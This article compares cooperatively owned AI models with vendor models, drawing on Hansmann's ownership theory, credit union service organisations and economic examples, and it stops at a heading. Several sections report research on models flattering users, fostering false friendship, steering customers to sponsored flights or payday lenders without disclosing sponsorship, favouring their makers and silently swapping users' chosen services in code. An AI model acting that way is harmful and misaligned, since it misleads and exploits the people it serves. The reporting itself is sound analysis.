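# Cooperatively owned AI models as an alternative to vendor models

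## What is a cooperatively owned AI model?

A cooperatively owned AI model belongs to an enterprise that the model's users control. The users may be people, such as patients, or organisations, such as hospitals and banks. These users, called members, each hold a share in the enterprise and can vote for its board, usually with one vote apiece. Most organisations today instead use a vendor model, whose owner sells access to it and answers to investors. Cooperatives are an old form of business. Rural electric cooperatives in the United States date from the 1930s and still supply power to about 42 million people, as R. Trebor Scholz and Mark Esposito note in the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

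The phrase "cooperative AI" also refers to research on AI agents that cooperate with one another or with humans, which is a different subject. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *Can AI Be a Commons?* (2026), by Denise Kasparian's research team, reserves the phrase for the older tradition of democratic ownership and examines who owns a system, who controls it and who benefits.

US credit unions already face the choice between the two kinds of supplier. A credit union is a bank-like cooperative that its depositors own, and most are tiny. Shoukat (2026) reports in *Why Credit Unions Don't Trust AI* that there are roughly 4,250 of them and that more than half hold under $50 million in assets. Suppose the manager of one of these wants a chatbot that tells a clerk what to do when a depositor dies and a relative asks for the account. She could subscribe to ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, or to a service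 from a company that credit unions own, such as CUltivate, which launched in February 2026 with a plan for majority ownership by credit unions (CU Times, 2026).

A cooperatively owned model and a vendor model may look much the same to a credit union clerk, and much of the manager's work in vetting them is the same too. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), the federal regulator, lists difficulties for any credit union with an outside AI supplier, including understanding how an algorithm reaches its decisions, complying with fair-lending law and protecting depositors' data.

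The difference between owning and subscribing matters when something happens that the contract does not cover, such as the supplier raising the price at renewal or replacing the model with one that answers differently. A vendor's customer can complain or leave, while a credit union that owns a share of its supplier can also vote against the people who made the decision. Subscribing alone does not give a credit union that vote; it has to invest to become an owner. CUltivate invited credit unions to invest in a funding round, according to the launch announcement on the website of Vizo Financial, one of CUltivate's founders.

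### Ownership as two rights

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann's definition of ownership works for all of these suppliers. *Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann, 2006) defines a firm's owners as those who hold both the right to control it and the right to its net earnings, meaning what remains after the firm has paid everyone it owes. Control in this sense is formal, so the shareholders of a large company own it even if they only vote occasionally for directors they have never met. Control rights are the power to decide whatever contracts leave open, such as a change to a model, its price or its rules. The same people usually hold both rights, because someone who runs a firm without a claim on its earnings has little reason to run it efficiently.

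Hansmann observes that the owners of a firm are nearly always people who also do business with it. Investors supply it with money, so he calls an investor-owned firm "a capital cooperative, as it were". A vendor and a cooperative therefore differ in which group of business partners has the two rights.

| Form | Who has control | Who has the claim on the surplus | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned vendor | Shareholders, according to their voting shares | Shareholders | Microsoft, which sells Copilot |
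| Cooperative of individuals | People who use the service, usually with one vote each | The members, mostly according to use, or the cooperative's reserves | MIDATA, a Swiss health-data platform that patients own |
| Cooperative of organisations | Member organisations, with equal votes or on another democratic basis | The same organisations, or the reserves | READ-COOP, whose members include archives and universities |
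| Credit union service organization (CUSO) | Whoever holds the shares: one credit union, several, or credit unions together with outside firms | The same shareholders | The Posh chatbot company |
| Foundation-run consortium | A board, often with seats for sponsoring firms | Nobody; the money stays in the foundation | Projects of the Linux Foundation |
| Public body | Officials who answer to a government | The public | Apertus, a Swiss language model |

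A cooperative differs from other companies in how its members vote and how it uses its surplus. The International Cooperative Alliance's *ICA Statement on the Cooperative Identity* (2026), a discussion draft of a revised text, makes one member, one vote the norm for primary cooperatives and lets cooperatives "at other levels" choose another democratic basis. Hospitals that formed a cooperative above the primary level could agree to give a large hospital more votes than a small one. The draft also limits the return on the capital that members must put in, and it lets a cooperative pay out surplus in proportion to each member's business with it. A clinic that sent ten times as many requests to a shared model as another would then receive ten times the payment, whatever it had invested.

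A CUSO is a looser arrangement. It is a US company that credit unions own wholly or partly and that provides services to them. According to NCUA's *Credit Union Service Organizations*, it is for-profit and legally separate from any credit union, and its owners may include trade organisations and individuals. A company that has only borrowed money from a credit union also legally counts as a CUSO. The regulator warns that a CUSO's incentives "may not always align with the credit unions it serves". Most CUSOs are not shared. NCUA's *CUSOs at a Glance 2025* (2025) counts 1,127 registered companies, of which 773 are wholly owned, normally by a single parent.

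Even when several credit unions share a CUSO, a small one may be buying from a firm that much bigger credit unions own. For example, ten credit unions helped found AI Studio in March 2026, and the founders named in CU Times' *New CUSO AI Studio Aims to Solve AI Adoption Challenges* (2026) include Altra, with $3 billion in assets, and Desert Financial, with $9.5 billion.

A vendor can also hold part of a CUSO. CU Times' *16 Credit Unions Invest in Posh, a Conversational AI-Focused CUSO* (2021) describes a chatbot company in which sixteen credit unions invested while the vendor, Posh Technologies, kept a stake. The parties did not disclose the split, so an outsider cannot tell whether the credit unions could outvote the vendor. Hansmann notes that a group of customers can set up an ordinary business corporation and restrict its shares to themselves, so legal form reveals little about who owns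 a company. To find out who owns an AI provider, one has to read its rules on who may hold shares, how votes are counted and where the surplus goes.

Foundations and public bodies fit the definition less well. Hansmann regards a nonprofit as ownerless, because somebody controls it but nobody may take its earnings. Sponsors of a foundation's project may have real influence over it but receive no dividend. He treats democratic governments as essentially consumer cooperatives, with citizens as the members. That comparison fits a single model poorly. Two Swiss federal institutes of technology, in Zurich and Lausanne, developed Apertus with public infrastructure, but a Swiss hospital that dislikes how Apertus behaves has no vote on that model specifically.

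Ownership can also change. Bank of America created the Visa card network and licensed it to other banks. Those banks came to fear that they were too exposed to Bank of America's decisions, and it eventually sold them the network. Banks owned MasterCard from the start, but it sold stock to the public in 2006. Converting a member-owned firm into an investor-owned one is called demutualisation, and it could also happen to an AI model owned by its users.

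### What a cooperative can own and what it can rent

An AI service has several parts, and one enterprise doesn't have to own them all.

The first part is data, meaning the text a model learns from and the documents a service looks up when it answers. For the credit union, these would be the regulator's guidance, its own policy manuals and perhaps a record of the questions clerks ask. A developer trains a base model on a far larger body of general text, and others can then make specialised models from it. Training is very expensive and produces a file of numbers, often many billions, called parameters or weights. Some developers keep the file private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run.

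The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training of the base model on chosen examples or preferences. Experienced staff might write good answers to typical questions or mark the better of two answers, and the training then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers of that kind more likely. Hospitals and banks often cannot pool their records for this. Federated learning lets them train a shared model without doing so. Each organisation trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes in the parameters to a coordinator, which averages them into the shared model.

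A behaviour specification is a written statement of how the model should act, and it serves as the target for fine-tuning. The credit union's specification might require the model to cite the rule behind each answer and never promise an applicant a loan. Trainers use the specification to choose training examples, and testers use it to grade the results.

The last two parts, inference and the interface, run every day. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests, using specialised chips that belong to the cooperative or a cloud company. The interface is what the clerk sees, along with any filters around it. According to Shoukat, CUltivate's interface blocks a Social Security number before it leaves the chat window.

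A cooperative can control different parts of an AI system. It might download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on members' documents and run it on rented chips. It would then hold its own copy of the parameters, subject to the developer's licence, and no outsider could withdraw or alter that copy. Another cooperative might write its own instructions, collect documents, build an interface and send each request to a vendor's model. Its members could vote on the instructions, documents and interface, but they would have no vote on the model that generates the answers.

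Advertising does not always make clear which of these a buyer is getting. CUltivate was advertised at its launch as a foundational model built for credit unions. Vizo Financial's *CUltivate AI* describes it as running on its own language model along with "other models and tools". Shoukat, after interviewing its chief operating officer, describes it as credit-union material layered on top of general AI models.

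The Platform Cooperativism Consortium's 2023 essay *Cooperatives Should Embrace the Opportunities of AI* argues that, because much AI code is already free to use, cooperatives could concentrate on co-owning trained models derived from data they also co-own. Developers now give away many base models too, so by the same reasoning members could concentrate on owning the data, the fine-tuned copy and the behaviour specification, which others could not simply download.

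Some cooperatives manage only data and may never own a model. Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher (2025), in *Data Cooperatives*, define a data cooperative as a member-owned organisation whose members contribute data, control its use together and share the benefits. They prefer to call the organisation a steward of the data, because each person keeps the rights to their own.

Strictly, a cooperatively owned AI model is a set of trained parameters that a member-owned enterprise holds and may change. The term is also used loosely for any AI service from such an enterprise, even one built on a vendor's model. The loose kind is cheaper to start, but the vendor keeps the control rights over the base model. In both kinds, all members are exposed to the model's faults. Researchers call it monoculture when many decision-makers rely on one model and so make the same errors. This can happen with a vendor's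 model or a cooperative's.

### Who counts as a user

Saying that "the users" own a model is also ambiguous, because the people who vote in the cooperative, the people who type prompts and the people affected by the answers are often different.

In a CUSO the voting member is a credit union, and in practice a manager or director casts its vote. The clerk who puts questions to the chatbot is on the staff and has no vote, although she is likely to be the first to notice when the answers get worse. Affected non-members are people, such as loan applicants, whom the model talks to or makes decisions about but who have no vote. Credit unions call their depositors members, but depositors are members of the credit union, not of the company that runs the chatbot. They elect the credit union's board, which appoints the manager who votes in the CUSO. A rejected loan applicant who isn't a depositor lacks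 even this indirect influence.

Whether depositors have a vote matters more when the model deals with them directly. In The Credit Union Connection's *Inside Cultivate* (2026), CUltivate's chief executive described a tool for employees and expected no interface for depositors for some time, so the tool affects depositors only through what employees do. Posh's bots talk to depositors directly. A Posh executive told CU Times that the banking bot can make payments, act as a personal financial adviser and market products, and that the bots can bring in income for the credit union. A credit union that part-owns such a bot gains when the bot sells a depositor a loan, whether or not the depositor needs one. User ownership does not address this conflict of interest if the credit union is the only user with a vote.

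A cooperative of individuals narrows the gap between the people who vote and the people a model affects. At MIDATA, patients decide whether researchers may use their health data, so the voters are the people the records describe. A hospital could still apply a model trained on those records to patients who never joined. A cooperative of organisations could instead give more people a vote. The International Cooperative Alliance draft provides for cooperatives with separate classes of members, and a hospital cooperative could create one for nurses or patients.

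*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), the scholarly taxonomy closest to the subject, gives some weight to this question of who has a say. It sorts shared AI institutions on a grid of forty cells. The rows are five layers of resources that a community might share: data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation (benchmarks, for instance), and energy. The columns are eight design principles that the political economist Elinor Ostrom drew from fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations: clear boundaries, a fair match between what members take and what they contribute, collective choice of the rules, monitoring, graduated penalties, cheap ways to settle disputes, legal freedom to organise, and nested levels of organisation for large systems. The paper's data cooperative, modelled on a credit union, sits in the data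 row. It scores well on collective choice, because members vote on how the organisation uses their data, and poorly on penalties and on monitoring once it grows large. It also lacks the computing power to do much with the data, so Garrido-Merchán expects it to last only if it joins with an arrangement that supplies some. The scores are his own reading of the literature, "a map, not a measurement", but the collective-choice column is a demanding test for any AI cooperative. Under Ostrom's principle, most people affected by the rules should be able to take part in changing them, and a chatbot company in which only credit unions vote would struggle to meet that standard.

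## Where do a vendor's interests part from its users'?

A vote on how a model is run is worth paying for only if the vendor would otherwise run it against users' interests. Vendors reply that doing so would be bad business, since customers can switch to a rival and a scandal would drive more of them away. Vendors also sign contracts and publish rules for how their models should behave. How much these incentives and commitments protect users depends on the particular conflict of interest.

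### Wrong targets and missed targets

A model can fail its users because its owner chose the wrong goal for it. A bank, for example, might set its chatbot to recommend whichever loan earns the bank the most. A model can also fail because training didn't achieve the owner's goal, even though the goal was good. The bank might want its chatbot to give fair advice but end up with one that agrees with whatever the customer already believes.

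A model's owner decides what to train it to do, so a cooperative could choose different aims from a vendor's. Cooperative ownership does little to prevent training from falling short of those aims. A cooperative would use much the same training methods as a vendor, and often start from a vendor's base model, so its model would have many of the same faults. Its members could insist on more testing before a release, which would help somewhat.

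The case for user ownership therefore depends on how many of the faults people complain about are vendors' choices. Scholz and Esposito, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, treat them largely as choices. They argue that ethical guidelines have no power over a system whose ownership rewards profit and scale. But it is often hard to tell from outside whether a fault was a choice. A useful check is whether the same fault appears in models whose makers gain little from it.

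### Flattery and engagement

A vendor that earns money from subscriptions or advertising benefits when people enjoy its chatbot and keep using it, and people tend to enjoy being agreed with. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing its release.

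*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI came to release an update that made its model flatter users. The company fine-tunes its models with several reward signals, which score their answers. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery. It had no release test for flattery. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

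The flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update was mostly a failure to meet the company's own aims. Its published behaviour specification, the Model Spec, already discouraged flattery, and the company reversed the update quickly. But OpenAI also chose to let the update's popularity outweigh its testers' doubts, and it admitted in its first statement, copied in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The account is OpenAI's own, so an outsider can't tell whether commercial pressure played a part.

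The episode complicates the case for cooperatives, because part of the trouble came from what users said they liked. A cooperative that trained its model on members' ratings would run the same risk. Its members might have sided with the testers, or they might have voted for the flattering version.

An older benchmark also suggests that the profit motive explains only part of this behaviour. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen et al., 2025) used 660 prompts to try to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour in 14 models, and used three of those models to judge all the answers. One kind, called user retention, is fostering a false sense of friendship with the user. It appeared in 77% of the relevant conversations. The rate was 93% for Mistral 7B, an open-weight model that people can run without paying its maker, and 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic sells. If the wish to keep customers were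 the main cause, Claude's rate would probably be the higher of the two. The prompts were adversarial and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary conversations today.

A published specification has some value to customers. Anyone could use OpenAI's to see that the GPT-4o update broke the company's own rules. But a specification is a statement of intent, and customers have little hope of enforcing it unless it is part of a contract. The same is true of OpenAI's promise, made after that update, to let behaviour problems block a launch.

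### Advertising and sponsored answers

Advertising is a clearer conflict, since the advertiser pays the vendor to influence the user. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that companies had earlier called chat advertising "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads on the free and cheapest paid versions of ChatGPT in the United States (OpenAI, 2026). By October the ads had spread to 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

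OpenAI defends its ads by saying they pay for free access. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), it puts ad revenue at an annualised $1 billion and says this helps keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week. Free access benefits users, and a cooperative without ads would have to find the money elsewhere. OpenAI also promises, in *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, that ads never influence answers and that it labels them and keeps them visually separate.

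Salvi and colleagues' experiments show why the separation matters. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so a reader choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Afterwards they asked readers whether the system had favoured any books, and if so, which. A reader's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed nothing.

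| How the system promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

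Placement alone did little, while persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled the rate. The labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. An ad that sits apart from the answer is closer to placement, so OpenAI's promise protects users from persuasion, the stronger effect, for as long as the company keeps it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a test of "Sponsored Agents" in *Reimagining advertising with AI*, in which a user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. This looks more like labelled persuasion, and it makes the boundary less clear than it was.

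*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 23 models from seven families would favour a sponsor when acting as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, encouraged but did not require them to favour certain airlines. Each model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

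In a second test, the customer asked for a particular unsponsored flight. When models brought up the sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. In a third test, a person in financial trouble asked for advice. The system prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders, where this would benefit the user. These lenders make short-term loans at very high cost. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended them, but every other model in that test did so in at least 60% of trials.

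The instruction to favour a sponsor gives the models the wrong goal, and an owner could leave it out. Some of the results look more like failures to pursue the goal the models were given. When Wu and colleagues told the models to serve only the customer, most moved in that direction, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsor more often than before, in many cases over 90% of the time.

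In this experiment, the booking site that rents the model did the steering, and the model's maker had no part in it. A credit union whose chatbot sells loans is in the same position as the booking site, no matter who owns the model. Its depositors would therefore need some say over the chatbot's instructions, or a rule against commissions.

Downloading an open-weight model doesn't remove the problem either. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, or as many as 71% when a different model judged the same answers. When the customer asked for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation, the rate fell to 1.0% for the open-weight models and to zero for OpenAI's. An instruction from the operator to serve the customer had less effect,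 cutting GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%.

The table helps only customers who know to ask for it. Maier and colleagues doubt that someone in financial distress will shop around. In their version of the payday test, both OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000.

Competition gives users some protection because models differ so much. A bank can choose a model that resists harmful promotion, and Anthropic has pledged to keep ads out of Claude. Reputation offers less protection, because users may not notice the problem. Users of the flattering GPT-4o could see that something was wrong, but fewer than one in four readers in Salvi and colleagues' study noticed unlabelled persuasion.

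Paid influence could be even harder to see. *AdSteer* (2026) describes a method that works ads into an answer by adjusting the probabilities of the next word as the model writes, so a vendor that keeps ads separate from its answers does so by choice. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that an answer can serve a sponsor without naming its product. An answer about retirement could favor actively managed funds over index funds without containing any sentence that could be labeled as an ad.

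Customers have little means of checking a vendor's promise that ads do not affect answers. Outside researchers usually test models through the programming interface that vendors offer to developers. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) sent 117 product questions, three times each, to both the consumer version of ChatGPT and its developer interface. For the same question, the two shared on average only 12% of the source websites they displayed. This difference is not evidence of paid influence, but it means that finding no ad influence through the developer interface proves little about what consumers see.

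Regulators have more power than customers here. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, which subjects it to independent audits and gives researchers access to data. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising. Organisations can avoid ads more simply by using OpenAI's Business, Enterprise or Education plans, which show none. Advertising is therefore currently a weak reason for a hospital or university on one of those plans to want its own model.

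### The maker's own products

A vendor could also gain by having its model recommend the vendor's other products. Kran and colleagues found that answers favoured the model's maker in 29% of the relevant conversations. The rate ranged from 1% for Mistral 7B to 64% for GPT-4. They conclude that companies explicitly designed some models this way, but their benchmark measured only the models' answers, which cannot show intent.

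A vendor's interests can differ from a programmer's when its model writes code that calls on an outside service, such as speech recognition. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, gave seven models 17,014 coding prompts and recorded whose services the code used. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured Google in eight of the 15 kinds of task that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all serve, which fits self-interest. But most of the other models favoured Amazon, with Google next, although neither company made them. Hardly any favoured Microsoft, even though it is a major investor in OpenAI and two of the seven models were OpenAI's. Zhang and colleagues could not inspect the training data and leave the cause open.

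The same study found that when users supplied working or faulty code for the model to change, the model replaced the user's chosen service with another provider's in about 2% of its replies. In a user test, 87% of participants did not notice such a switch, so a firm could end up paying for a service it never chose.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that a model can be biased towards its maker without orders from an owner. Across 72 experiments and about 41,000 queries, the researchers varied what a model was told about its identity. In one experiment, they posed as a hospital considering a medical chatbot and asked GPT-4o to rate the chatbot's safety on a seven-point scale. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated a GPT-based chatbot 4.77 and a Gemini-based one 4.61. When told it was Gemini, it rated them 4.57 and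 5.12. Across all the practical tests like this one, answers favoured the option linked to the assigned identity 65.6% of the time, and telling the model to be neutral barely changed that.

The preference followed the name in the prompt, regardless of who had made the model. It appeared even when the researchers told models that they were "Kingo", an invented model, and asked about its invented maker. A cooperative's model given its name and owner would probably favour the cooperative's services in the same way. Anyone who controls the system prompt, including a customer who rents a model, may be able to fix this by leaving out the model's identity. GPT-4o showed no significant preference between model names when the prompt omitted its identity.

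*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found a similar bias toward well-known brands, with no sponsor involved. Models strongly preferred these brands when products were otherwise identical, but the preference disappeared once the products differed in quality.

### Customers' data

What customers type is valuable to a vendor, which can use it to train later models or choose ads. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of a conversation and to the user's past chats. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that interprets what the user wants over several turns, combined with an auction for the ad. A chatbot without ads is not necessarily private. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite research that found that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity all shared consumer data directly with companies such as Meta, Google and TikTok for advertising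 and analytics.

Organisations usually get better terms than consumers. Vendors' business contracts commonly bar training on the customer's data unless the customer agrees. This is the easiest of the vendors' commitments to enforce, because a customer can sue over a breach, but breaches are hard to detect. A model's parameters do not list the documents it was trained on, so the customer would need to see the vendor's training records. A large bank may be able to negotiate a right to audit those records, but a credit union with under $50 million in assets probably can't.

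A cooperative would also want to train on its members' data, since that data may be its main advantage over a general model. Its members could vote on which data to use and would share in the result. An organisation that mainly wants to keep its records in-house can run an open-weight model on its own machines without a cooperative.

### Changes the customer cannot refuse

Vendors also change their models after customers depend on them. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. It did not announce in advance the update that made the model flattering, because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle changes. Advance notice would help a hospital prepare, but the hospital would still have no right to keep the old version.

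When Maier and colleagues replicated an earlier study, GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, against about 71% implied by the earlier results. They suspect that OpenAI had retrained the model under the same name. The change, if it happened, was good for customers, but a bank that had checked the old version for fair lending would still have had to test again, and might not have known to. Maier and colleagues also could not get access to GPT-5.1 or GPT-5 Mini, two of the four OpenAI models they wanted to retest.

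Access can also depend on politics. Scholz and Esposito give the example of the International Criminal Court, which relies on Microsoft's infrastructure and has faced threats from the Trump administration. A user-owned cooperative that rented the same infrastructure would face the same risk.

A vendor can openly raise its prices even when its model works as intended. A contract can fix the price, and sometimes the model version, until it expires. After that the vendor can set new terms, and the customer can only accept them or leave. In a mild example from 2026, users of free ChatGPT could avoid the new ads only by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer daily messages. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays can leave easily, but leaving is much harder for a hospital that has trained its staff on one model, connected it to patient records and tested it for safety. A vendor that knows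 this can charge the hospital more.

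## When does economic theory favour user ownership?

A hospital that fears a price rise at renewal can negotiate a better contract, or it can become an owner of its supplier. The theory that Hansmann set out in his 1996 book *The Ownership of Enterprise* compares the costs of the two. He calls everyone who sells to a firm or buys from it a patron, so a model company's patrons include its customers, its staff and the investors who supply its money. Patrons who deal with the firm only by contract risk exploitation. Patrons who own it escape much of that risk, but they have to supervise managers, agree among themselves and absorb losses. Ownership should go to the group for which this total is lowest:

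*the owning group's cost of ownership + the cost of contracting with every group of patrons, given who owns the firm*

The total covers every group because a change of owner affects the others. If hospitals owned a model company, investors would lend to it instead of owning it. They might fear that the hospitals would take too many risks with the loan, and would then charge more interest. Hansmann thinks investors own most companies because lenders can't easily control what a firm does with a long-term loan. The case for investor ownership is therefore stronger when an AI supplier needs more money.

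Hansmann also expects firms with a poorly suited form of ownership to lose out over time, provided that ownership is easy to reassign and that law and taxes don't favour one form. By that reasoning, the dominance of investor-owned AI vendors is evidence against user ownership, but only weak evidence because the industry is so young.

### The costs of renting a model

The simplest cost of contracting is a monopoly price, which Hansmann says rural electric cooperatives let their customers avoid. Monopoly is currently a weak reason to form an AI cooperative. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that the price of tokens, the word fragments by which vendors bill, fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and that competition overtook technology as the main cause in May 2024.

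Competition for new customers does not protect customers who can't leave afterwards. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) explains that even models of similar ability respond differently to instructions that mean the same thing, so a firm that switches may have to rework its prompts and safeguards. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), as tokens get cheaper, vendors' margins shift to tools, interfaces and stored memory, which are harder to move to another vendor.

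Some of these switching costs are smaller than they look. Vendors keep a processed copy, or cache, of a long conversation and charge less for reusing it. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared continuing a conversation with one vendor and sending the same text to another that had no cache. The first request to the new vendor cost about 13 times as much as continuing with the old one for 10,000 tokens, and 26 times as much for 200,000. But the new vendor was 44–47% cheaper than the old one's price for uncached text, so the customer lost a discount but paid no penalty for moving. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes a larger move, in which the startup Lindy reportedly switched all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. For a hospital, though, new safety tests and staff training could easily cost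 more than the tokens.

Users have a better reason to own their supplier when they can't judge the quality of what it sells. Early in the 20th century, American farmers could not tell good fertiliser or hybrid seed from bad, and investor-owned producers took advantage. Farmers responded by forming cooperatives to make and sell both. Customers of a rented model have a similar problem. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could advertise a model with 70 billion parameters and answer with one of 8 billion, while the customer sees only the text that comes back. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that outside auditors usually can't see the provider's logs either, and that checks based on the style of the answers are often unreliable. A cooperative that runs its own copy of a model has little reason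 to cheat its members in this way, but one that resells a vendor's model has the same problem as any other customer.

Hidden quality has other remedies. Investor-owned firms won back the fertiliser and seed business, partly because federal disclosure rules let farmers see what they were buying. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) designs a purchasing platform that sends queries to competing providers, estimates the quality of each, and gradually sends more queries to the cheapest one that meets the customer's quality threshold. Both remedies need someone to measure quality. A platform can check whether computer code passes a test, but it could not easily check whether a chatbot gave sound advice about a dead depositor's account.

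Private information also makes bargaining costly. *the ownership of firms* (2018), a post on the economics blog Antidismal summarising Hansmann's book, explains that customers and firms hide what they know when the other side could use it against them. A hospital's records of a model's mistakes would help a vendor improve the model, but they would also reveal how badly the hospital needed the improvement. A hospital that part-owned the supplier would have less reason to withhold them. Banks might still hide data from a cooperative if their competitors were members.

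Finally, a long contract is risky because future prices are hard to predict. By Du's estimate, a customer who fixed a token price in 2020 and was still paying it in 2026 would have been paying roughly 600 times the market rate. Life insurers had a similar problem in the 19th century, because inflation could make a policy with fixed payments worth far more or less than either side expected. When policyholders owned the insurer, they gained as owners whatever they lost as customers. The same would be true of members of an AI cooperative.

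### The costs of owning one

Owners have to watch their managers. Hansmann regards farmers and franchisees as good at this, because they deal with the firm constantly and depend on it. A credit union whose clerks use a chatbot all day is in a similar position, at least for faults that clerks can see. But every member benefits from good supervision, whoever does it, so in a large cooperative each has little reason to do it, and many may not vote. Managers can then retain more of the earnings than members would like, building a large reserve that makes the managers' position safer.

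Owners also bear losses. An investor can spread money over many companies, but a small credit union that puts much of its spare capital into one AI supplier cannot. Hansmann doubts that this difference determines who should own a firm. Families own most American grain farms, for example, despite volatile prices and heavy dependence on one or two crops.

Ease of making decisions together seems to matter more than spreading risk. Farmers' marketing cooperatives typically handle a single crop, which leaves members less protected against a bad year but gives them similar interests. The Antidismal summary retells Hansmann's example of a broken lift in a four-storey cooperative building. If residents of the lower two floors are in the majority and never use the lift, they will vote for the cheapest repair, even if a faster one would be worth far more to the people upstairs. A children's hospital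 in a cooperative of general hospitals could be outvoted in the same way when a paediatric feature needs fixing.

Equal owners also find it hard to punish one another. Hansmann suggests this is why fast-food outlets rarely own their franchise company, which must be ready to expel an outlet that damages the brand. Banks that shared a chatbot might likewise be slow to cut off a member that misused it.

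### Setting a price

The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore modelled part of this comparison mathematically. *The Governance of Exchanges* (1996) and *Cooperatives vs. Outside Ownership* (1998) compare a firm owned by its customers with one owned by an outsider. The outsider wants profit and, without close rivals, restricts supply to raise the price. A cooperative follows its median member, who is in the middle when members are ordered by what they want. That member's choice can win a majority against any other.

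Suppose ten firms each want one subscription to a model. The first values it at 1, the second at 2, and so on up to 10, and each firm costs 1 to serve. A monopoly vendor that must charge everyone the same price maximises its profit by charging 6. Five firms buy, and the vendor makes 5 on each, for a total profit of 25. At a price of 5 or 7, it would make 24. The five customers value the service at 40 in total and cost 5 to serve, so the total surplus is 35, of which the customers keep 10.

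A cooperative that charges 1 can serve all ten firms. Together they value the service at 55 and cost 10 to serve, so the surplus is 45. The extra 10 comes from the firms that value the service at 2 to 5, which would pay what it costs to serve them but not the vendor's price.

Competition between vendors would push the price down towards 1, giving customers the same result without the trouble of ownership. A vendor that could charge each firm exactly what the service was worth to it would also serve all ten, but would keep the whole 45.

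The example leaves out fixed costs, such as fine-tuning, which are the same however many firms use the model. Suppose these total 20. The vendor can pay them out of its 25. The cooperative has nothing left over at a price of 1, so it must charge its members a fee. If it splits the 20 equally, the firms with the least to gain drop out and the fee rises for the rest, until seven members remain and pay about 2.86 each. The surplus after fixed costs is then 22, compared with 15 under the vendor.

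If fixed costs were 30, the vendor would not build the model, even though the ten firms' combined benefit would exceed the cost by 15. A cooperative charging an equal fee would also fail, because members would keep dropping out until none were left. It could raise the money only by charging more to the firms that benefit more. If every firm paid two-thirds of its benefit, the total would be exactly 30.

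Hueth argues in *Missing Markets and the Cooperative Firm* that a firm run for its customers can make such projects possible by asking for contributions before it spends anything. Customers have more reason to be honest about what a service is worth to them if the firm won't use the answer to overcharge them. Still, the customer firm that values the model at 10 would save money by pretending to value it at 3.

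### Voting on a setting

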